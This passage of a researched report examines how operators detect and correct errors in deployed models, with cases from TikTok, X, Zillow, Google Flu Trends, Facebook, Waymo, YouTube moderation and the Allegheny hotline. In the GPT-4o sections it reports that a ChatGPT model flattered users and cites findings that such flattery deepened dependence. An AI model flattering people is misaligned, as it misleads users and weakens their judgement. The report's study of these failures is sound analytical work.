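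Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 videos from the results. It then went through 200 videos in its main feed, watching the ones on its topic and skipping the rest. TikTok adapted quickly. Videos on the account's topic made up 44.5 per cent of the feed for cooking and betting accounts, and 38 per cent for fitness accounts. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5 per cent, and betting and fitness made up 1.5 per cent each.

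The researchers then copied the viewing histories to new accounts to try different responses from the same starting point. In a preliminary test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 per cent for accounts that began skipping it, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that pressed the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history. The accounts that pressed the button had first watched each video, so TikTok gave the button more weight than the viewing.

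The main experiment had five runs per topic. After another 200 videos, some accounts stopped skipping or pressing the button and started watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account got significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that had kept refusing them.

| Topic | Button worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
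|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The "Not Interested" button was usually the stronger signal, and its effects lasted better. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* reports that unwanted topics may return within minutes once users stop pressing it, but doesn't mention that the accounts where this happened had also gone back to watching the videos. Someone who had changed her mind would do that, but so might someone who was trying to give up gambling and had a weak moment. TikTok can't distinguish the two from viewing alone, and in five of the 15 runs the new viewing outweighed 200 videos' worth of earlier refusals.

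The automated accounts never liked or shared anything, and they didn't replace the interest they were rejecting with a new one. Real users are less consistent, so the button may work better or worse for them. Five runs per topic are too few to establish that betting content returns less often than cooking content.

Even when the button works, it corrects one person's feed but not necessarily the model that ranks everyone else's. It also works only if people use it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that few users use such controls, although the choices of those who do agree well with surveys and measures of quality.

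### The case for engagement

Platforms can reasonably reply that people usually engage with things because they value them. The best public evidence for that view is in a paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which came out of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Over three months, these users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. Several platforms have run such experiments for longer and found that people with chronological feeds also come back less often. Returning is harder to dismiss as a reflex than clicking on an infuriating headline, though people also return out of habit.

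In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. This is partly because the normal feeds ranked posts by measures of quality as well as engagement, and the chronological feeds used neither. The experiment is therefore evidence for the whole ranking system, not for ranking by engagement alone.

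Many of the workshop's participants said that higher engagement goes with lower quality for some content, especially politics and health. They also believed that giving weight to quality keeps users for longer, and two experiments suggest that a company could miss this benefit if it looked only at short-term results. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality measures for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

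A platform usually tests a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Tests of that length would probably have favoured the worse version in both cases. Users who find a feed unpleasant may take months to leave, so measuring the same thing for longer can correct some errors without anyone having to agree on a better proxy. But it can't correct a fault that users never stop enjoying.

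### Asking people instead

Surveys can reveal some of those faults. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already asked users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. A platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small minority produces most of the clicks and comments. Few people answer, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported that the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means they account for about 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the variation in those answers. Averaged over many posts, even such weak predictions can improve a ranking, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person wants a particular post.

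The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also cared about the balance and diversity of their feeds as a whole, which questions about single posts can't capture. They distinguished the posts that drew engagement from the posts they thought an ideal feed should favour. Neither set simply reflects their true preferences, because someone who says he wants serious news but reads gossip may be failing to live up to his own standards or giving the answer that sounds better.

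After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Social media companies have found long-term satisfaction hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to a ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. For example, if a change lowered satisfaction by a hundredth of a standard deviation, a company would need survey answers from about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. An effect that small might still matter across the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

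A less ambitious approach is to change the ranking directly and check that people still like the result. Northwestern (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters and promoted posts likely to start a constructive discussion. Over two months, participants saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much.

Survey answers could eventually reinforce errors, as clicks do. YouTube already trains a model to predict survey answers and uses the predictions to rank videos. If a company also judged its ranking by those predictions, it would reward any change that raised them, even when the model was wrong about what people want. To find such mistakes, the company would have to keep surveying a random sample of users and leave some of their answers out of training.

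## When people adjust to the model's errors

When OpenAI rolled back the flattering GPT-4o in April 2025, ChatGPT's answers went back to what they had been, but the rollback didn't help users who had already acted on bad advice. Withdrawing a model stops only its future outputs, and by then people may have formed habits, made contacts, changed their minds or grown attached to it. After the sleep-reminder campaign, what lasted seems to have been the platform's estimate of each user's tastes, which the platform could in principle have reset, unlike changes in the users themselves.

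### Turning X's feed on and off

X lets users choose between a "For you" feed, whose posts an algorithm selects and orders, and a "Following" feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks. The researchers worked independently of X, and 4,965 people completed the study, published as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

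About three quarters of these people had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The study measured the effect of turning the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who did not, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets for some results.

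| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
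| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

All the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent range 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. If turning the algorithm off undid this shift, the index should have fallen by a similar amount among people who did so. It rose by 0.02, and the paper's figures imply a range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a full reversal is very unlikely.

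Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. The algorithmic feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological feed (27.3 against 21.5 per cent) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3 against 26.7 per cent). People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32), while people who turned it off kept following similar kinds of account. Suppose a user follows 20 accounts, then follows five activists she discovers through the algorithmic feed. If she goes back to the chronological feed, she will see posts from all 25.

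A browser extension let the researchers check part of this account by recording what was in participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study, even if they had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who had turned the algorithm on had 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds (2.6 to 15.5). The size of this effect is uncertain because only 599 participants ran the extension at that stage, and most of them had probably begun on the algorithmic feed.

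The argument has a gap because nobody in the study turned the algorithm on and then off again. One group turned it on and a different group turned it off. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were somewhat older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who like to control what they see may also react differently to an algorithm. The algorithm may also never have affected its long-term users much, in which case turning it off would have had little to reverse.

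The study found no effect in either direction on which party people identified with, or on affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers suggest that these attitudes are too settled to change in a few weeks. The shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to be sure.

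The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020, described earlier, also replaced an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Those experiments only turned the algorithm off, and doing that on X had no effect either, so they don't show that feed algorithms have no influence on politics, though many people took them as evidence of that. Gauthier and colleagues point out that experiments in which people left Facebook altogether did find some political effects, perhaps because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. The platforms differ in other ways, so none of this shows that turning on Facebook's algorithm would have changed anyone's views.

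Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) called the work rigorous but said seven weeks was too short to show what years of exposure do, or whether the effect later fades. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies data and complexity in Rome, argued that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in that country and year happened to be conservative content. The same design might push opinion another way elsewhere.

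A shift in opinion is not itself an error. Someone who starts to care more about crime after reading a conservative activist may be better or worse informed than before, and no recorded outcome exists to check her opinion against. The case matters here because of how the effect lasted. If a faulty feed had introduced people to accounts that sell fake cures, those accounts would stay on their lists after the feed was fixed. The platform would also have to deal with the lists, for instance by asking people to review the accounts they had found through its recommendations.

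### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People can also become attached to the model itself and resist its removal. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. So many paying customers asked for it back that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes some users as attached to the model and calls its style people-pleasing. This was not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, however.

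OpenAI (2026) later gave two reasons for bringing GPT-4o back. Some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model, especially creative brainstorming, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI used this feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust how warm ChatGPT should be. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because these improvements were in place and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the old model each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, outside developers could still use it in their own software.

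The protests therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. The 0.1 per cent figure doesn't show that its users had stopped caring about it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the figure counts people on free accounts, who hadn't regained access to the model. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1 per cent could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

Users' attachment to a model is a poor guide to whether it is good for them. Wanting a familiar tool back is reasonable, and the protests don't prove that GPT-4o was harming anyone. But *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They found that flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair their conflicts with others, while increasing their trust in the AI, their preference for it and their dependence on it. If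 so, the users most affected by flattery may be the ones who object most when a company removes it. Their preferences can then influence the next model, as feedback from GPT-4o's users influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's account gives no sign that flattery came back along with the warmth, but users who want warmth may be hard to tell apart from users who miss flattery.

### Learning a model's bias

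Many organisations have staff check a model's outputs before acting on them. This works less well if the staff come to share the model's errors. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether this happens. They had 50 people look at groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and say whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad than happy, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled 65 per cent of new groups as sad.

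The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy, much as the photo-tagging model described earlier would label every doubtful case "nurse". When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53 per cent of them "sad", the faces did not help predict the answers, so it labelled every group "sad", the more common answer. When they trained it on correct answers with 3 per cent switched to produce the same imbalance, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

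Another 50 people then did the task alongside the classifier that had learned from the first group. They answered, saw its label, and could then change their answer, which they did about a third of the time when the label disagreed with them. Their initial answers also drifted, from 51 per cent "sad" in the first of six blocks to 61 per cent in the last. People who saw another person's answers instead did not drift. People who saw the classifier's labels but believed they came from a person reached only 55 per cent, so part of the effect came from knowing that the labels came from an AI.

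People can learn good judgement from a model in the same way. In another experiment, participants estimated what share of a group of dots was moving to the right. Their own estimates became more accurate when they worked with an accurate algorithm and more biased when they worked with a biased one. The two algorithms had about equal influence, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Pictures from a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, also influenced people's judgements. White men made up 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers. Participants were asked which of six people pictured was most likely to be a financial manager, and after seeing some of the generated pictures they chose the white man 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent.

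An operator that counts how often its reviewers overrule the model could easily mistake this kind of drift for improvement, because the count will fall as reviewers pick up the model's bias, just as it would if the model got better. If the operator then retrains the model on their decisions, the next version will learn the bias from the people who were supposed to correct it. Glickman and Sharot measured only part of this loop, since they didn't train a second classifier on the biased answers. They also didn't test whether the bias lasted once people stopped working with the AI.

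### Following biased hiring suggestions

In a survey cited in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80 per cent of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. To see how much protection this review offers, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people four minutes to read five candidates' CVs and asked them to choose three for a job. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, which helped hide the study's purpose. Participants who didn't pick him had to choose either both white candidates and one of the other two, or one white candidate and both of the others.

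They chose once without help and then with simulated AI recommendations. The "moderate" bias in favour of white candidates copied the average bias of three real language models, and the researchers reversed it to get the opposite condition. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
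| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Total bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Total bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People matched moderate bias almost exactly and resisted total bias only slightly. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

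The design made the AI easy to follow. The four candidates were equally good, so nothing in their CVs contradicted the AI's suggestions, and participants lost nothing by using those suggestions to break a tie. Each person also saw only three sets of recommendations, too few to notice a moderate bias. Real recruiters see more candidates, with larger differences between them, and face the consequences of their choices. But a recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time would also find it hard to spot a bias that shows up only across many vacancies.

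### The call screeners who overrode wrong scores

Screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better with a faulty model. Since August 2016, they have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A software fault gave the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the values in a family's records, so some scores were wrong, usually too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the correct ones, which the county calculated later.

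Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, screeners referred for investigation nearly 60 per cent of those whose scores were mistakenly low, but only about 30 per cent of the others. If they had just followed the scores, they would have treated calls with the same displayed score alike. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

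The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Calls scored as highest-risk carried a flag, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Screeners sent 66 per cent of all flagged calls for investigation and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake, which suggests they caught some of the mistakes. However, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a fuller analysis by the same researchers, found signs that screeners tended to go along with mistaken flags, though it included only 41 of them.

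Screeners may also have corrected some errors by ignoring the scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If a screener disregards a score of 12, an error in that score doesn't affect the decision. The Allegheny screeners didn't ignore the model altogether, though. After its launch, they investigated 77 per cent of the calls it rated most dangerous, up from 65 per cent of similar calls before.

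The most plausible reason the results differed from those in the laboratory is that the screeners had other evidence. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were wrong. A low score for a family with a long history of neglect would look odd. The screeners also had more time, about half an hour for a call and its paperwork, and more at stake, because a wrong decision could leave a real child in danger. They seem to have overridden mistaken flags less reliably, which fits this account because overriding a flag took extra effort.

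De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggested that learning the job before the model was introduced helped screeners. But Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found no evidence that experienced screeners were better at compensating for the wrong scores, although newer staff generally followed the scores more closely. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which ones an employer would need to copy.

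The screeners corrected individual decisions without knowing that the model was faulty. It kept producing wrong scores until February 2019, two and a half years after its launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed the fault sooner if the software had displayed the inputs behind each score. But staff might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the original records.

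## Errors that cost the operator money or show up in its measurements

Allegheny County worked out the correct scores only years after its screeners had used the wrong ones. An operator is much better placed to correct errors if it learns the true outcome soon, learns it for every decision, and bears the loss when the model is wrong. An electricity supplier that forecasts tomorrow's demand meets all three conditions. Within a day or two it knows how much power its customers used, and it pays for the difference between that and the forecast. A lender falls short because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Few well-documented cases meet the conditions as fully as the electricity supplier does, and the ones below fall short in different ways.

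### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought and resold homes. To make money, it had to predict what a home would later sell for and offer enough below that price to cover repairs and selling costs. Suppose it forecast a sale at $400,000, expected costs of $30,000 and paid $360,000. It would make $10,000 if the forecast was right, but lose $20,000 if the home sold for $370,000.

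Zillow bore the whole loss when it overpaid, and each resale gave it an actual price to compare with its forecast. When an owner turned down its offer, the home often sold to someone else at a price Zillow could look up. But owners had more reason to accept an offer that was too high than one that was too low. Even forecasts that were right on average would therefore have led Zillow to overpay for the homes it bought.

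Zillow also bought homes based on new forecasts faster than resales tested its old ones. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

Zillow at first blamed a labour shortage for its difficulties (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). On 1 November Bloomberg reported that the company was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its staff. In its quarterly results, Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, or nearly 8 per cent of the average price in the offer to investors.

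Zillow made those purchases at most four months before the announcement, but that was long enough for the error to carry over into the next quarter. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. It had already committed to buying many of these homes, and RISMedia (2021) reported 8,200 under contract.

The losses stopped Zillow from overpaying, but it closed its home-buying business instead of repairing the model. Rich Barton, its chief executive, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow also said, in a statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, that the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would tie up too much capital for too low a return. Lower offers would have protected the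 company against overpaying, but fewer owners would have sold to it, and the business would have stayed small. Prices were moving unusually fast during the pandemic, so it isn't clear whether Zillow had a bad model or whether no model could have forecast prices well enough.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the same figure from its own surveillance, about two weeks late. Google had built the model to predict the CDC's figures, so it could check every estimate once the CDC published.

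The estimates were still badly wrong. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that Google's flu estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) showed that the problem extended beyond one winter. Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, according to a passage quoted in BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* Errors in neighbouring weeks tend to go together, so these are not 108 independent tests, but chance is still a poor explanation for so many overestimates.

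Lazer and colleagues found a simple way to correct Google's estimates, which was to combine them with the CDC's latest figures and keep recalibrating the result. This did substantially better than either source alone. In the crudest version, if the model had estimated 6 per cent for two weeks ago and the CDC now reported 3 per cent for that week, Google would halve this week's estimate. Lazer and colleagues concluded that such corrections would have removed most of the error without anyone working out why searches had become misleading.

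Google reworked its flu model in the autumn of 2013, after about two years of nearly constant overestimates. It probably took that long partly because a wrong flu estimate cost Google no money, whereas a wrong house price cost Zillow tens of thousands of dollars. Lazer and colleagues put more weight on "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace older measurements instead of adding to them. The two explanations are compatible. A company that sees its model as a replacement for the official figures has less reason to keep using those figures to correct it.

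### Facebook's five-month search for a bug

Google could have corrected its flu estimates without knowing the cause of the error, but Facebook's engineers did not have that option when, in October 2021, they noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, the main stream of posts that users see. Facebook's ranking was supposed to reduce the reach of posts that outside fact-checkers had found false, but it was increasing their views by as much as 30 per cent worldwide.

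The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks and then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*. Up to half of all News Feed views may have been exposed to the problem. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it had traced the cause to a software bug. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) reports that the bug dated from 2019.

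Those details help explain why diagnosis took five months. When a fault comes and goes, an engineer who changes something just before it fades may think she has fixed it. The bug's age was probably a bigger obstacle. Engineers usually start by looking for what changed shortly before the trouble began, but the faulty code had been in place for about two years, so going back to the previous month's version would not have removed it.

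*Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) treats the delay as evidence that the company can't control its own systems. That may be right about the size of the system, but the engineers spotted the surge in Facebook's measurements and kept looking for its source. Better measurements of the same kind would only have confirmed that something was wrong.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

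An operator that hasn't found the cause of a fault can still stop using the model where it fails. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did so several times in 2026 after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Because Waymo owns its cars, its recalls are formal filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and the repair is usually a software update. The table's April to June events come from one such filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later events come from two accounts of a second filing: Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

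| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it dealt with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated its software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
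| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | Waymo updated its software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed for construction | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November; Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the last of these entries to 5 November, which would put it before the software update, not after.

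The day after the seven cars entered closed lanes in May, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving without waiting for a diagnosis. Engineers then found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The June update addressed each problem and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

The freeway suspension protected road workers, but it also kept Waymo from learning how well the new software worked in ordinary freeway traffic. A lender that stops lending to a group similarly can't learn whether its members would repay, though Waymo could still test its cars on closed courses.

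A repair to a rare error also takes time to check. Eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November is about one every 4.6 days. At that rate, a useless update would be followed by three days without an incident about half the time. The operator would need about two weeks without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen, and longer if incidents come in clusters, as they did in May.

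None of the autumn's closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. Even if that figure is right, the cars could still have a fault that hasn't yet caused a crash. The figure better supports letting the cars keep running on other roads, which California did.

Outsiders supplied evidence as well as pressure. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that a motorist filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and that the video spread widely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited that incident along with those in construction zones. A spokesman told KQED that these incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the ones in May (*‘Hazard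 to Public Safety’*, 2026).

By the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix for closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished an update for a different fault on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. That fault was discovered when a car followed a police officer's directions at a junction and had a collision after something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

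### What monitoring and rollback need

Waymo's handling of an earlier fault shows what good monitoring involves. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In September 2025 Waymo widely deployed software that changed how its cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its stop sign was still out, because the software had wrongly determined that they were in the bus's way.

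According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. The Field Safety Committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule on 30 October, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case.

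The engineers could recognise a rise because they had a baseline, the rate of such events before the fault. A baseline has to account for the amount of driving, since a growing fleet will pass more buses even if its software stays the same. It also has to be specific to the type of event. Waymo's overall crash rate would not have revealed this fault, because none of these events led to a collision.

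The operator then needs a threshold at which someone must investigate. Suppose a fleet normally has four such events a week, at random times, and a bad update doubles the rate.

| Alarm goes off at | False alarms with normal software | Average time to detect the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 events in a week | One every 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10 events in a week | One every 2.4 years | 3.5 weeks |
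| 12 events in a week | One every 21 years | 9 weeks |

A low threshold wastes engineers' time and may lead them to ignore the alarm, while a high one leaves the fault on the road for longer. The choice is easier with a larger fleet, because if it normally has 40 events a week, a jump to 80 is obvious within a week. A simpler alarm would have been enough for Google Flu Trends, such as one set to go off after ten overestimates in a row. It would have gone off because 100 overestimates with only eight exceptions among them must include a run of at least 12.

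An operator that has saved an earlier version can restore it to remove a fault before anyone has repaired it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Waymo instead wrote new code for the school-bus fault, which took longer but kept the release's other improvements. Rollback works only if the saved version lacks the fault and still suits current conditions. It would not have helped Facebook, whose bug was two years old, and an older forecast would probably not have helped Zillow in a changed housing market. When there is no good version to restore, the operator can limit where the model runs. Waymo did this on freeways and for flooded roads. For flooded roads, it had tightened its weather limits by April 2026 while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA (2026).

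Detecting an error leads to a correction only if someone has the authority to act on it. Waymo's committee could order an urgent update or take cars off freeways, but the Facebook data scientists who wanted to cut the weight of the angry reaction had no authority to make that change.

Even with all of this in place, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, recorded violations after the fix, and the school district had documented 23 by late January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). At least one had a different cause. The NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator, found that on 12 January a car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on, and the assistant wrongly answered no. The software fix may have worked as intended while other faults produced the same result. An alarm that counted every car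 passing a stopped bus, rather than only those affected by the diagnosed fault, would have caught this case.

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, prompted by media reports, almost two weeks before Waymo's committee approved the fix. In November 2026 it opened another after finding that most of the incidents reported during the first had happened after the fix. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). In June Waymo alone decided when its cars were ready to return to the freeways. In California the Department of Motor Vehicles must now agree too, and it will keep its ban until the company demonstrates that it has corrected the problem.

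## Appeals against content moderation decisions

When Zillow overpaid for a house, the loss appeared in its accounts. A social media company loses almost nothing when it wrongly removes a post, and its records show only one more removal among millions. However, the person who wrote the post usually notices and can appeal. Platforms grant many of these appeals, but restoring a post corrects only that one decision.

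### From removal to restoration

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of an injured protester, and the platform's software mistakes it for praise of violence. On a large platform, the picture typically goes through these steps:

1. A classifier, a model trained on earlier moderation decisions, estimates how likely the picture is to break a rule. The platform also compares the picture's digital fingerprint with those in its matching banks, which hold fingerprints of images it has already banned.
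2. If the classifier's score is high enough or the fingerprint matches, the platform removes the picture or sends it to a human reviewer.
3. The platform tells the photographer which rule she supposedly broke and may put a strike on her account. Enough strikes can cost her the account.
4. She appeals, if the platform allows it and she thinks it's worth the trouble.
5. A reviewer, or more software, looks at the picture again.
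6. If she wins, the platform restores the picture and cancels the strike.

Meta closes some appeals automatically, without a second review. Facebook and Instagram received more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024, according to Meta's *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board*. In 2023 the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta created to judge selected moderation cases, asked Meta to publish its criteria for closing appeals automatically. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* lists this among the requests the company declined.

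When a photographer successfully appeals the removal of a picture, the decision changes only that picture and her account. To correct the classifier, the platform has to add the picture to its training data, labelled as acceptable. One example among millions won't change much, but many similar ones may teach the classifier to recognise such pictures. If the picture was removed because it matched a fingerprint in a bank of banned images, someone has to delete that fingerprint. This immediately protects every copy of the picture, but no other picture.

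Platforms have a big advantage over lenders in dealing with selective labels, because a platform that has kept a removed post can have someone review it.

### YouTube with fewer reviewers

YouTube's classifiers normally send suspicious videos to human reviewers, who decide what to remove. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that these decisions help train the classifiers, and that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. When the pandemic sent many reviewers home in March 2020, YouTube let the software remove many videos without review, knowing that it would take down more videos that broke no rules. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos up.

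YouTube's removals roughly doubled, to 11.4 million in the second quarter. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The extra mistakes probably came more from YouTube's decision to act on less certain predictions than from a new fault in the classifiers.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
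|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 (3.0%) | 325,000 (2.9%) |
| Videos restored on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
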